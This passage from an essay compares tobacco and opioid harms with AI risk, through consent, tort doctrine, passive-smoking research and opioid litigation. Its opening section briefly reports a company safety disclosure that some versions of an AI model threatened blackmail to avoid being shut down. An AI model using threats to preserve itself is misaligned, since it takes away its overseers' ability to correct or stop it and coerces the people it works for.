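# Who Bears the Risk: Leaded Gasoline and PFAS, Cigarettes and Opioids, as Precedents for AI

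## Who bears the risk of a hazardous product

Hazardous products differ in whom they hurt. Cigarettes and prescription opioids mostly harmed the people who used them. Leaded gasoline, which American motorists began to burn in 1923, harmed people who breathed the air near traffic, whether or not they drove. PFAS, a large family of synthetic fluorine compounds that break down extremely slowly, got into the drinking water of people who had bought nothing from the factory responsible. Lead and PFAS also reached people in other countries and people not yet born. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) cite histories like these as precedents, and their choice matters because the products harmed different groups.

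In an interview that CBS's *60 Minutes* aired in November 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI firms could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and stayed silent about them. He objected to the silence, which a company can remedy by telling people what it knows. Anthropic does some of this. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, a Fortune article about the interview, mentions a May 2025 safety report in which Anthropic disclosed that some versions of its Opus model had threatened blackmail to avoid a shutdown.

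A disclosure like that is useful to a customer. Around 300,000 businesses used Anthropic's AI at the time of the interview, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, and each could read the report and decide whether to give the model access to its email. Someone who has no account with any AI company can't respond by cancelling one. A warning on a cigarette packet gives a smoker a reason to stop, but a warning on a gasoline pump would have done very little for a child living beside the road unless someone else, such as a legislator or regulator, acted on it. CBS News also noted that when the interview aired, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their systems for safety.

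### Who decides, who gains and who faces the danger

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sorts the people involved in a risk into three roles: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the person exposed to the risk. He calls the roles "distinct but compatible", since one person can hold two or all three. The next step in his method is to identify which combinations of roles raise an ethical problem.

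Suppose a man owns a flat and puts off servicing his gas boiler to save money. He made the decision, he keeps the money, and he breathes the fumes if the boiler leaks. Most people would call him foolish, but nothing worse. If a woman lives in the flat above, she faces some of the same danger, though she had no say and saves nothing. If the man then moves out and lets the flat without servicing the boiler, he still makes the decision and keeps the savings, but his tenant and the woman upstairs bear nearly all of the danger from the same boiler.

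The maker of a commercial product usually decides how to design it and whether to sell it, and it gains from each sale. The people in danger are either users, who buy, take or operate the product, or third parties, who are exposed to its harm without using it (the law often calls them "bystanders"). A "risk bearer" is anyone in either group who would suffer the harm if it occurred. Cigarettes and opioids are consumer-product cases because most of the harm fell on users, while leaded gasoline and PFAS are third-party cases because most of the harm fell on people who had not chosen the exposure.

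In the same interview, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI. His interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of the rival company OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, in Rogelberg's account. The board of a cigarette company is also unelected by the public, but a smoker has at least some control over what its decisions do to his lungs, because he can decline to buy the cigarettes.

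The three roles show who stands where, but they leave out how much the exposed people understood and what they could have done about it. Five questions fill in the rest:

1. Did the exposed people choose the risk?
2. Did they know about it?
3. Could they leave?
4. Did they gain from the product?
5. How far did the harm reach across borders and generations?

The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The woman above the boiler might know the danger and still be unable to afford another flat. A family might never have chosen the power station at the end of the road but still benefit from its electricity.

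### Why choice matters

People usually care about choice because of consent. Informed consent is agreement by someone who understands the risk and is free to refuse it. A surgeon may cut a patient who has given informed consent, but cutting an unwilling patient is assault. A patient who agrees without being told of the danger has not consented to it, and neither has one who knew the danger but could not refuse.

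The legal defence of assumption of risk rests on a related idea, that the injured person knew of the danger and accepted it. Tobacco companies relied on a version of it for decades. A surgeon must obtain consent before she operates, whereas a defendant raises assumption of risk afterwards, arguing that the injured person's own conduct amounted to acceptance. A company therefore has some reason to prefer customers who knew just enough to lose in court but much less than they would need for an informed decision. The defence is very weak against a third party, who made no purchase that could count as acceptance.

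People endanger one another all the time, mostly without owing anyone compensation. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the American legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) argued that victims should have a right to compensation when the risk that injured them was not mutual, meaning that it was "greater in degree and different in order" from any they imposed in return. Two pilots who fly in the same area endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other for a collision unless one of them flew carelessly. A homeowner under the flight path poses no danger to the aircraft overhead, so if it falls on the house, the aircraft's owner should pay, however careful the pilot was.

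Fletcher's central example is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case (the shared name is a coincidence). A landowner built a reservoir, and the water broke through an old shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir was legal, and the landowner was not liable for the negligence of his independent contractors, but the courts still made him pay. Fletcher's explanation is that a reservoir in coal country exposed the miners to a kind of danger that they were not used to and did not create for anyone else. He thinks the case would have gone the other way in textile country, where the reservoir would have been one source of flood risk among many other people's mills and dams.

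This rests on a principle that Fletcher modelled on the political philosopher John Rawls: each person has a right to as much security from risk as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. The rival approach, which he called the paradigm of reasonableness, weighs a risky activity's harms against its benefits, and victims get nothing if the benefits are greater. This is hard on third parties, because small benefits to millions of buyers can outweigh the ruin of a few thousand neighbours.

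Fletcher's principle has limits when applied to hazardous products. It supports compensation, but he explicitly said that it gives no right to stop the activity, since society may need to distribute some risks unequally. Compensation works only if someone is alive to collect it and someone solvent is left to pay. He also allowed excuses, including unavoidable ignorance. In a Utah case he cited, blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court excused the company because nobody would have anticipated it. A manufacturer that had read about its product's hazards in its own laboratory reports could not use that excuse.

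The test of mutual risk also does not, on its own, separate users from third parties. A smoker poses no danger to the cigarette company, so the risk between them runs one way, as it does between the company and a child in the smoker's house. We have to return to consent to distinguish the smoker from the child. *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (Slavny, 2024) goes further and finds no compelling moral reason to care about mutuality in itself. It argues that two other considerations override mutuality: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who received the benefits of the risky activity. That looks right for the cases at hand, and it is why the list above includes whether people could leave and whether they gained. The homeowner under the flight path has a strong claim because she can do little to keep a falling aircraft from hitting her house. Her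 claim would be weaker if she had bought the house cheaply because of the airport.

### How much more risk people accept when they choose it

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it. His paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumes that society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, accident statistics show what risks people find acceptable, and there is no need to survey them. Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

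Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, explain how Starr arrived at his famous ratio. He estimated the risk of death and the benefit for a handful of activities, then drew one curve for the voluntary activities and another for the involuntary ones. On both curves, the risk that people tolerated seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so that R = kB³, where R is the risk, B is the benefit and k is a constant for each class of activity. The ratio is the gap between the two curves, with k about 1,000 times larger for voluntary activities than for involuntary ones.

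Otway and Cohen, who worked on a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, refitted the curves to Starr's own data and could not reproduce his cubic relationship between risk and benefit. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and one of these, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its place on the chart was arbitrary. The other three gave a power of about six. With these exponents, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk falls by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles, and the two risks are equal where the curves cross. Otway and Cohen judged that any fixed ratio from such data "would seem speculative", and they admitted that so few points hardly justified their own curves either.

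The benefit figures were unreliable too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally defensible method, based on utilities' output, gave at most $100. On a cubic curve, a tenfold error in the benefit produces a thousandfold error in k, as large as the whole effect Starr reported.

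So the figure of 1,000 should not be relied on, but the direction may still be right. Otway and Cohen themselves thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in what people accept. Their more basic complaint was that accident records show how large a risk was, not how large people believed it to be. That is a serious problem for inferring consent from behaviour. Millions of people may live with a danger for decades because they have judged it worth the benefit or because nobody told them about it, and the death statistics would be the same in either case.

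In 1978 a group of psychologists instead asked people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risk, the benefit and the acceptable level of risk of 30 activities and technologies. The participants rated most current risks as too high, which counts against the theory that society has already settled on acceptable levels. The risks they perceived were not systematically related to the benefits, but the levels of risk they would accept did rise with benefit, roughly as Starr had supposed they should.

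The same volunteers also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, and voluntariness was correlated with several of the others. They rated nuclear power as involuntary, but also as unfamiliar, uncontrollable, delayed, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, so it is hard to say how much of people's objection to such a hazard is to the lack of choice. The volunteers were also seventy-six members of one civic group, not a representative sample of the public. Still, the survey fits the modest version of Starr's claim, that people hold imposed risks to a stricter standard, though for several overlapping reasons and by no fixed multiple.

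### Degrees of choice

Motor vehicles were one of the four points on Starr's involuntary curve, even though people buy cars freely and many enjoy driving. A worker whose town has no buses has about as much choice about driving as about having a job, and a pedestrian has not chosen the traffic at all.

Most real cases are mixed in this way. A smoker who started at fifteen and is addicted at forty once chose to smoke, but it is fair to question how far smoking is still a choice. A patient who takes an opioid has chosen to trust a doctor, and may have no opinion about the drug itself. Someone who lives in a polluted valley can leave if she can sell her house. Motorists who bought leaded gasoline were users of the product, but they were also third parties because they breathed the exhaust from other people's cars.

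Consumer-product cases and third-party cases are therefore the two ends of a scale. It runs from an adult who knows the danger, can stop using the product at any time and gets something they want in return, to a person in another country or century who gets nothing from the product and never hears of the company that made it.

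## Cigarettes: harm to smokers and to the people around them

Tobacco companies argued to American juries that an adult who buys cigarettes with a health warning on the packet has accepted the risk, and juries usually agreed. According to a legal opinion that the Norwegian government published, the smoker's responsibility for choosing to smoke was still "the centerpiece" of the industry's response to customers' lawsuits.

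A successful assumption-of-risk defence traditionally barred the plaintiff from recovering anything, whatever the manufacturer had done. Most American jurisdictions have since merged the doctrine into comparative fault, under which the jury splits responsibility between the two sides by percentage. This change did little for Rose Cipollone, although it appears more favourable to smokers.

### Rose Cipollone's lawsuit

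Cipollone began smoking in 1942, when she was about sixteen. In August 1983, ill with lung cancer, she and her husband Antonio sued three cigarette manufacturers under New Jersey law. She died in 1984 and Antonio died after the trial, so their son Thomas took the case to the US Supreme Court. Justice John Paul Stevens (1992), in *Supreme Court Rules Cigarette Labeling Act Preempts Some State Tort Law Claims*, summarised the family's accusations that the companies had passed over a safer design, failed to warn smokers, broken assurances in their advertisements, misrepresented the dangers and conspired to keep medical evidence from the public.

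In 1988, after a four-month trial, the jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy but found that one company, Liggett, had failed in its duty to warn smokers before 1966 and had broken assurances about its cigarettes. The jury also found that Cipollone had "voluntarily and unreasonably encountered a known danger" and assigned her 80% of the responsibility for her injuries. Under New Jersey law, a plaintiff who bears most of the blame cannot recover damages, so her estate got nothing. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken assurances. According to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, an encyclopedia entry on the trial, this was the first such award in tobacco litigation.

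The jurors' findings are hard to reconcile. *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, explains that they held Liggett's failure to warn to be a cause of Cipollone's smoking and death, so they must have thought a warning would have made a difference to her. But someone who already knows the danger learns nothing from a warning. Perhaps she knew that smoking was bad for her but not how bad. The opinion from the Norwegian government also draws this distinction between general and specific risks.

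The Supreme Court considered whether the warning labels that Congress required had barred lawsuits like this one. From January 1966, American cigarette packets had to carry a caution that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The Federal Trade Commission had wanted warnings in advertisements too, but Congress ruled those out, partly to keep differing rules from burdening the national economy. In 1969 Congress strengthened the label and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes.

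Stevens reasoned that a damages award counts as a "requirement", because the threat of one changes a company's conduct much as a regulation does. A smoker could therefore no longer win by arguing that advertisements after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, or that cheerful advertising had neutralised the label. Smokers could still sue over deliberate lies, broken promises, conspiracy, and a company's testing and research. Only four of the nine justices supported this way of dividing the claims. Three would have allowed all of them, including Harry Blackmun, who called the court's conclusion about the 1969 law "little short of baffling". The family dropped the case later that year without collecting any money.

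A law meant to inform smokers ended up protecting cigarette companies. It blocked claims that were easier to prove than fraud, and it gave defence lawyers a simple answer whenever a smoker said she hadn't known the risks.

### How free the choice was

Cipollone started smoking at a typical age. According to the US Surgeon General's 2012 report on youth smoking, nearly nine in ten American adults who had ever smoked daily first tried a cigarette by the age of eighteen. Nicotine is highly addictive, and early use makes long-term dependence more likely, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). A typical smoker therefore first decides to smoke when she is too young to be legally bound by a car loan, and makes many of her later decisions to smoke while addicted. WHO also reports that, in countries with survey data, an average of over 60% of smokers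 intend to quit.

Smokers also had to judge the danger while manufacturers worked to obscure it. According to the Norwegian government's *Informed consent*, a warning must match the gravity of the hazard, and the manufacturer must not neutralise the warning by other means. As early as 1964, the Federal Trade Commission complained that cigarette advertisements linked smoking with glamour, romance and youth.

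In 1999 the US Justice Department sued the major cigarette manufacturers under a civil racketeering law, in *United States v. Philip Morris*. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the diseases smoking causes and how addictive nicotine is. She also found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to keep smokers addicted, while publicly denying it. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009. The Cipollone jury had rejected a similar accusation in 1988, but by the time Kessler ruled, lawsuits and leaks had made millions of pages of the industry's internal documents public.

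The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *No Smoking* (1989) that ignorance and addiction each undermine a smoker's consent. He thought smokers needed to do more than repeat the statistics, because people who know a risk often fail to apply it to themselves. His argument about addiction applies even to well-informed smokers. An adult who takes up an addictive drug gives up some of her power to choose later, and Goodin saw no more reason to hold her to that than to a contract selling herself into slavery.

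Goodin also answered the charge of paternalism. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want to quit, and would often rather act on the second wish. Parliament of Australia's *The 'nanny state' and freedom of choice* cites his view that a policy that helps people follow such "preferred preferences" respects their own priorities.

Libertarian writers replied that many smokers chose to smoke knowing the risks. Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993), a magazine review of a book by the economist Kip Viscusi, argues that health officials never consider that people might smoke because they like it. Viscusi reported that smokers know about the risks and, if anything, overestimate them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, emphasised his finding that smokers also take more risks than non-smokers in other parts of life, which suggests that smoking reflects their general attitude to danger. A writer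 in Reason argued that "addiction" simply means that quitting has "significant costs". Many smokers have quit despite these, and since 2002 the United States has had more former smokers than current ones.

This is a good argument against treating smokers as helpless, but a weaker defence of the manufacturers. The people who managed to quit are not representative of everyone who tried, and much of the worst disease falls on those who never stopped. Viscusi's survey was also conducted about two decades after the first warning labels, so it is little evidence of what a teenager understood in 1942. A smoker can overestimate the danger to smokers in general and still expect to quit long before it harms him. And if a company makes quitting harder and lies about having done so, its customers can hardly have accepted the added difficulty.

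Smokers' consent was probably close to genuine for an adult who started in the 1990s after reading the warning on the packet, and very weak for a teenager who started in the 1940s. Schmidt (2021) argues in *Freedom of choice and the tobacco endgame* that respect for freedom does not rule out a complete ban on cigarettes, because the public health gains outweigh the loss of choice.

### What the smoke did to non-smokers

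A smoker can't consent to the risk on behalf of people nearby. According to *Second-hand smoke causes to nearly 1.7M deaths globally* (2026), a newspaper report on recent research, most of the smoke they breathe comes unfiltered from the burning tobacco and contains more toxic and carcinogenic material by volume than the smoke the smoker inhales. Until 1981, there was very little evidence that second-hand smoke could cause cancer in nonsmokers.

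That year Hirayama, an epidemiologist at the National Cancer Centre in Tokyo, published *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer* (1981), which followed 91,540 non-smoking Japanese wives, all aged 40 or over at the start, for 14 years. Japan suited the study because 73% of men smoked but only 15% of women did, so many women who had never smoked lived with a smoker. Starting in late 1965, interviewers had questioned nearly everyone aged 40 and over in 29 districts, asking husbands and wives separately about their habits. Hirayama matched their answers to death certificates and grouped the wives by how much their husbands smoked. Lung cancer had killed 174 of the wives. The death rates below allow for differences in age and occupation.

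| Husband's smoking | Wives | Lung cancer deaths | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or occasional | 21,895 | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1–19 a day | 44,184 | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more a day | 25,146 | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

If husbands' smoking made no difference, chance would produce a trend this strong only about once in a thousand studies. Hirayama also found that husbands' drinking had no significant effect on wives' lung cancer, and that husbands' smoking had no apparent effect on wives' deaths from stomach or cervical cancer. If smokers' wives had merely been poorer or less healthy than other women, some of these comparisons should probably have shown a difference too.

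The absolute risk was small, at about nine extra deaths a year for every 100,000 wives of heavy smokers. The study also estimated a wife's exposure to smoke from her husband's smoking habit, which is a crude measure because some couples spent much more time together than others.

The tobacco industry responded with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign against Hirayama's paper. Ong and Glantz report in *Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* that the advertisements reached an estimated 80% of Americans. They also quote an internal industry memo from 1981, according to which "Hirayama was correct" and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade body, knew it. Glantz had long campaigned for smoking restrictions, but the memo came from the industry's own files.

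A decade later the companies tried again with a study of their own. Hong and Bero reconstructed the project from internal documents in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*. Philip Morris and five other companies paid for it, an American law firm managed it, and a scientist at British American Tobacco was to be its "behind-the-scenes" director. The first draft listed two Japanese researchers as the authors. The published paper had one author, an industry consultant, and acknowledged tobacco money without disclosing who had run the study.

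The study's argument was reasonable. Researchers interviewed 400 married Japanese women and tested their urine for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The tests suggested that 22 of the 106 women who said they had never smoked were smokers. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so if many of Hirayama's "non-smoking" wives smoked in secret, their own cigarettes could explain some of the extra cancers. This justified more research, and by then other scientists had done a lot of it. Ong and Glantz count 13 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer by 1986, when the US Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. Kessler later found that the companies had deceived the public about this danger as well.

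Flight attendants breathed their passengers' smoke for whole shifts in a closed cabin. In 1991 Norma Broin, a flight attendant with lung cancer who had never smoked, sued the tobacco companies on behalf of herself and tens of thousands of non-smoking colleagues. The companies could not easily argue that these plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. In 1997, part-way through the trial of *Broin v. Philip Morris*, the companies settled and agreed to pay $300 million for a medical research foundation. The attendants received no damages from the settlement, but they kept the right to sue individually. In those suits, for several diseases, including lung cancer, the companies would have to disprove that second-hand smoke can cause the disease. In return, the attendants gave up any claim to punitive damages.

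### How many people die

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to WHO, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke. Cigarettes count as a consumer-product case because more than three-quarters of those who die are tobacco users, but the harm to third parties is also large.

*Global, regional, and national prevalence of second-hand smoke and attributable disease burden* (GBD 2023 Second-hand smoke Collaborators, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It attributes 1.66 million deaths in 2023 to second-hand smoke, with a range of 1.33 to 2.07 million, and estimates that 2.71 billion people were exposed, including 767 million children under 15. Euronews (2026), citing the same study, reports that 1.49 billion women were exposed. WHO's total is close to the study's, but it comes from the same research programme, the Global Burden of Disease,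 so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because a death certificate doesn't record whose smoke caused a heart attack. The researchers estimated how many people breathe second-hand smoke and combined this with estimates of how much it raises the risk of nine diseases and conditions.

The share of the world's population exposed to second-hand smoke has fallen by about 22% since 1990, after adjusting for age. But because the population has grown, the number of people exposed has barely changed worldwide and has nearly doubled in sub-Saharan Africa.

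### From warnings to smoke-free places

Warnings on cigarette packets could do little for flight attendants, who were exposed to smoke unless the passengers stopped smoking. In 1986, the year of the Surgeon General's conclusion about secondhand smoke, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended a ban on smoking on domestic flights. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990. Today 79 countries, with over a third of the world's population, have comprehensive smoke-free laws, according to WHO. Governments also kept the warnings, and 110 countries now meet WHO's standard for large graphic warnings.

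It is harder to establish how much of this change came from the evidence of harm to others. Ong and Glantz write that official reports on passive smoking helped bring about local clean-air laws, but they assert this in a short commentary and don't compare places that had such laws with places that didn't. Hong and Bero describe Hirayama's paper as one of the most frequently cited in regulatory proceedings, but officials can cite a study in support of something they would have done anyway. Some restrictions also came years before Hirayama published. Arizona restricted smoking in some public places in 1973, and Minnesota went further in 1975. Many people disliked the smoke, and as fewer Americans smoked, fewer voters had a reason to oppose restrictions.

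However, the laws are what one would expect if harm to others was the main reason for them. They cover offices, restaurants and aircraft, where people share air, but leave adults free to smoke alone, which would be an odd way to protect smokers from themselves. Industry executives also seem to have expected the evidence to matter, given how much they spent on discrediting it. The research probably strengthened and sped up a movement that had already begun, though the bans might have happened without it.

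These laws did least for people like the women in Hirayama's study, who breathed the smoke at home.

### Answers to the five questions

Most smokers chose to start, but usually as teenagers, and before 1966 cigarette packets carried no warning. Smokers knew some of the danger, though less than the manufacturers did. They could quit, but addiction made quitting harder. Smoking gave them pleasure and also relieved cravings that earlier cigarettes had caused.

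The people around smokers did not choose to breathe the smoke and gained nothing from the cigarettes. Before the 1980s, hardly anyone could have told them that the smoke might give them cancer. A wife could avoid it only by leaving her husband or persuading him to quit, a flight attendant could resign, and a young child could do nothing.

Tobacco is sold worldwide, and according to WHO, about four in five of the 1.2 billion people who use it live outside high-income countries. The smoke stays local, so a government can keep it out of restaurants without other countries' cooperation. Smoking during pregnancy can harm a child before birth, but people born in 2100 will not breathe smoke from cigarettes lit today.

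## Prescription opioids: harm that began with a patient and a doctor

Unlike a smoker buying cigarettes, a patient needs a prescription to lawfully buy a strong opioid, so a doctor must first decide that the drug is worth its risks. That should make the patient's choice better informed than the smoker's, but only if the doctor knows the drug's effects.

In January 1996 Purdue Pharma, an American company owned by the Sackler family, began selling OxyContin, a pill with a large dose of oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine. The pill released the drug slowly and relieved pain for 12 hours, but anyone who crushed or dissolved it got the whole dose at once and an intense high.

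### What Purdue told doctors

Purdue wanted primary care doctors to prescribe OxyContin for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, a market that opioid makers had barely touched. It reassured them mainly by claiming that people were unlikely to abuse the drug. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) drew on internal company documents obtained from three states. They report that Purdue built its marketing campaign around a sentence in OxyContin's original label, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The sentence said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue also relied heavily on a 100-word letter to the editor from 1980 to claim that the risk of addiction was "much less than one percent".

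A busy family doctor could do little to check either claim. OxyContin prescriptions rose from about 317,000 in 1996 to 7.2 million in 2001.

In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a federal felony, according to Restructuring GlobalView's *In Purdue Pharma the Supreme Court Fires a Canon of Construction* (2024), and Purdue paid more than $600 million in fines for misleading advertising. Sales of OxyContin still reached $3.1 billion in 2010. Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020, as part of an $8.3 billion settlement. Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* reports that the conduct behind the two pleas included misleading regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors. A patient whose doctor takes money from the drug's maker isn't getting independent advice and probably doesn't know it.

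The law also relies on the doctor as an adviser. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, which most American states follow, a drug maker meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, and usually does not have to warn the patient directly. The reasoning is that the doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the drug's risks against it. If the company misinforms the doctor, its warning is inadequate and the rule no longer protects it, but by then the patient has already taken the drug.

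In 2018, a lawyer for Purdue, quoted by Alpert and colleagues, instead blamed the epidemic on doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and on people who supplied pills or street drugs illegally, adding that "Purdue has no control over those persons". If that fully explained the epidemic, OxyContin's launch should have had little effect on the number of deaths.

### States that required a special form

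Because Purdue launched OxyContin nationwide, its effect is hard to separate from other changes in the 1990s. Alpert and colleagues got around this by using an older prescribing rule that was in force in five states in 1996. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe the most tightly controlled medicines, including OxyContin, on state-issued triplicate forms. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregularities. Doctors found the forms a nuisance and worried about government scrutiny. In 2001 only about 58% of California's doctors requested any.

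Purdue's focus groups before OxyContin's launch showed that doctors in triplicate states would hardly ever prescribe the drug. The resulting report recommended that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". By 2000, distributors were supplying over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person to non-triplicate states as to triplicate states.

The study compares how overdose death rates changed in the two groups of states after 1991–1995:

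Effect = (change in states without the forms) − (change in states with the forms)

This comparison is valid if death rates in the two groups of states would otherwise have moved in parallel. They roughly did before 1996, although the five states with forms started with higher rates. Within a few years of the launch, rates in the other states had overtaken theirs.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in states without forms | Increase over the expected rate |
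|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

In the first period, the states without forms had 5.46 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Subtracting the estimated effect of 1.29 leaves an expected rate of 4.17, so the actual rate was 31% higher than expected. The paper estimates that from 1996 to 2017 these states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths, and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths, if they had required the forms when OxyContin arrived. The five states with forms also received some OxyContin, so the comparison may understate the drug's total effect.

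Several checks support the result. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that was mostly exempt from the forms, sold at nearly identical rates in both groups of states. Suicides and alcohol-related liver deaths did not follow the same pattern, as they might have if economic despair explained the difference. The gap also remained among large cities alone, and between the four biggest states with forms and the four biggest without.

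It is harder to tell whether the forms themselves saved lives or whether Purdue's decision to market less in those states did. Indiana and Michigan had dropped their triplicate forms in 1994, two years before the launch, and their overdose deaths then rose almost exactly as in states that had never had such forms. The five states that still had forms at the launch kept their low growth in overdose deaths even after they had all dropped the forms by 2004. The study concludes that marketing was the main driver. That is plausible, but two states are a small sample, and the study had no state-by-state record of Purdue's early marketing. It relied instead on payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016, when the states without forms at the launch still received 44–71% more per person in connection with OxyContin.

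There is strong evidence that OxyContin's launch led to many more deaths, and somewhat weaker evidence that salesmanship rather than paperwork made the difference. Either way, the lawyer's explanation is incomplete because, although doctors and illegal suppliers contributed, Purdue influenced how much OxyContin reached them.

### People who never had a prescription

Justice James Winchester wrote for the Oklahoma Supreme Court in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* that few deaths occurred when people used prescription opioids as prescribed (Winchester 2021). But diverted pills, which people sell, steal or give away, generally begin as somebody's prescription. Alpert and colleagues cite earlier research that found wider access to opioids through Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, increased both diversion and overdose deaths. A teenager who takes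 a pill from his grandmother's cabinet is a user of the product, but no doctor has told him anything about it.

In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse, and some people who had been misusing the old pills switched to heroin. Dealers later mixed fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, into the heroin supply. From 2014 deaths from synthetic opioids rose much faster in states that had not required triplicate prescription forms. In 2019 illicit drugs accounted for 73% of the 49,860 American opioid deaths, according to *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the clinical evidence. OxyContin's launch probably led to some of the fentanyl deaths, even among people who had never taken OxyContin.

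Opioids also harmed people who never took them. A baby whose mother took opioids during pregnancy can go into withdrawal soon after birth, whether the mother bought the pills on the street or followed her doctor's instructions. Opioid overdoses killed 47,600 Americans in 2017, and some of them left young children for grandparents or foster parents to raise.

Local governments paid for ambulances, police, addiction treatment and foster care. In Oklahoma, a trial judge put the cost of one year of the state's response at $465 million, spread over 21 government programmes.

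### Public nuisance lawsuits

Governments could not recover these costs simply by suing on behalf of individual patients. Companies would also have argued in each case that the patient had misused the pills. Thousands of state, local and tribal governments sued, and many relied on public nuisance, which the Ohio Supreme Court defines as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public".

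The idea of a public nuisance goes back to twelfth-century England, where the king could act against people who blocked public roads or waterways. Later examples include keeping a pond that bred malarial mosquitoes and storing explosives in the middle of a city. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the person responsible to end the nuisance or pay for ending it. Governments argued that abatement for opioids meant paying for treatment and prevention.

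Most trial courts allowed the claims to proceed, according to a commentary on the Oklahoma case, also titled *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*. This helped plaintiffs even before a verdict, because companies that face a trial often settle. Oklahoma sued three groups of manufacturers in 2017. Purdue settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. Johnson & Johnson went to trial, and the judge ordered it to pay the full $465 million. The state appealed, seeking 20 years of funding, or about $9.3 billion.

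In November 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Johnson & Johnson, leaving the state with nothing from the company. It held that a public right is a right to something everyone shares, such as air, water or a road, rather than the sum of many people's separate injuries. The court listed public nuisances it had accepted in the past, including water pollution from a landfill, crude oil spills and forty cats in one home. It also objected that the trial judge had held the company liable for the harm from all opioids prescribed in the state, though the company had sold only 3% of them. And it feared that manufacturers could become liable for their products forever.

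This is close to the distinction between third-party and consumer-product cases. Oil in a stream can affect everyone who uses the water, whereas opioids reach people individually. But Oklahoma's statute defines a nuisance as an unlawful act that, among other things, "injures or endangers the comfort, repose, health, or safety of others", and a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or a large group. An epidemic that fills a state's hospitals and foster homes seems to fit that definition. With one justice dissenting, the court relied instead on how earlier judges had applied the definition. It acknowledged that thousands of Oklahomans had suffered, but said that public nuisance law gave no remedy.

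Two Ohio counties, Trumbull and Lake, lost for a different reason. They accused Walgreens, CVS and Walmart of filling opioid prescriptions without controls to catch illicit ones. A federal jury sided with them, and they won a $650 million judgment, according to ABC News' *Ohio Supreme Court sides with pharmacies in appeal of $650 million opioid*. The pharmacies appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court whether state law still permitted such a claim.

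In December 2024 the court answered no. Writing for the majority in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, Deters (2024) explained that in 2002 the court had allowed a public nuisance lawsuit over gun sales. The legislature then amended Ohio's product liability law so that a product liability claim "also includes" any public nuisance claim about how a company makes, markets or sells a product. Because the same law abolishes all judge-made product liability claims, it barred the counties' claim. The court did not need to decide whether the pharmacies had harmed the public.

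### The Purdue bankruptcy

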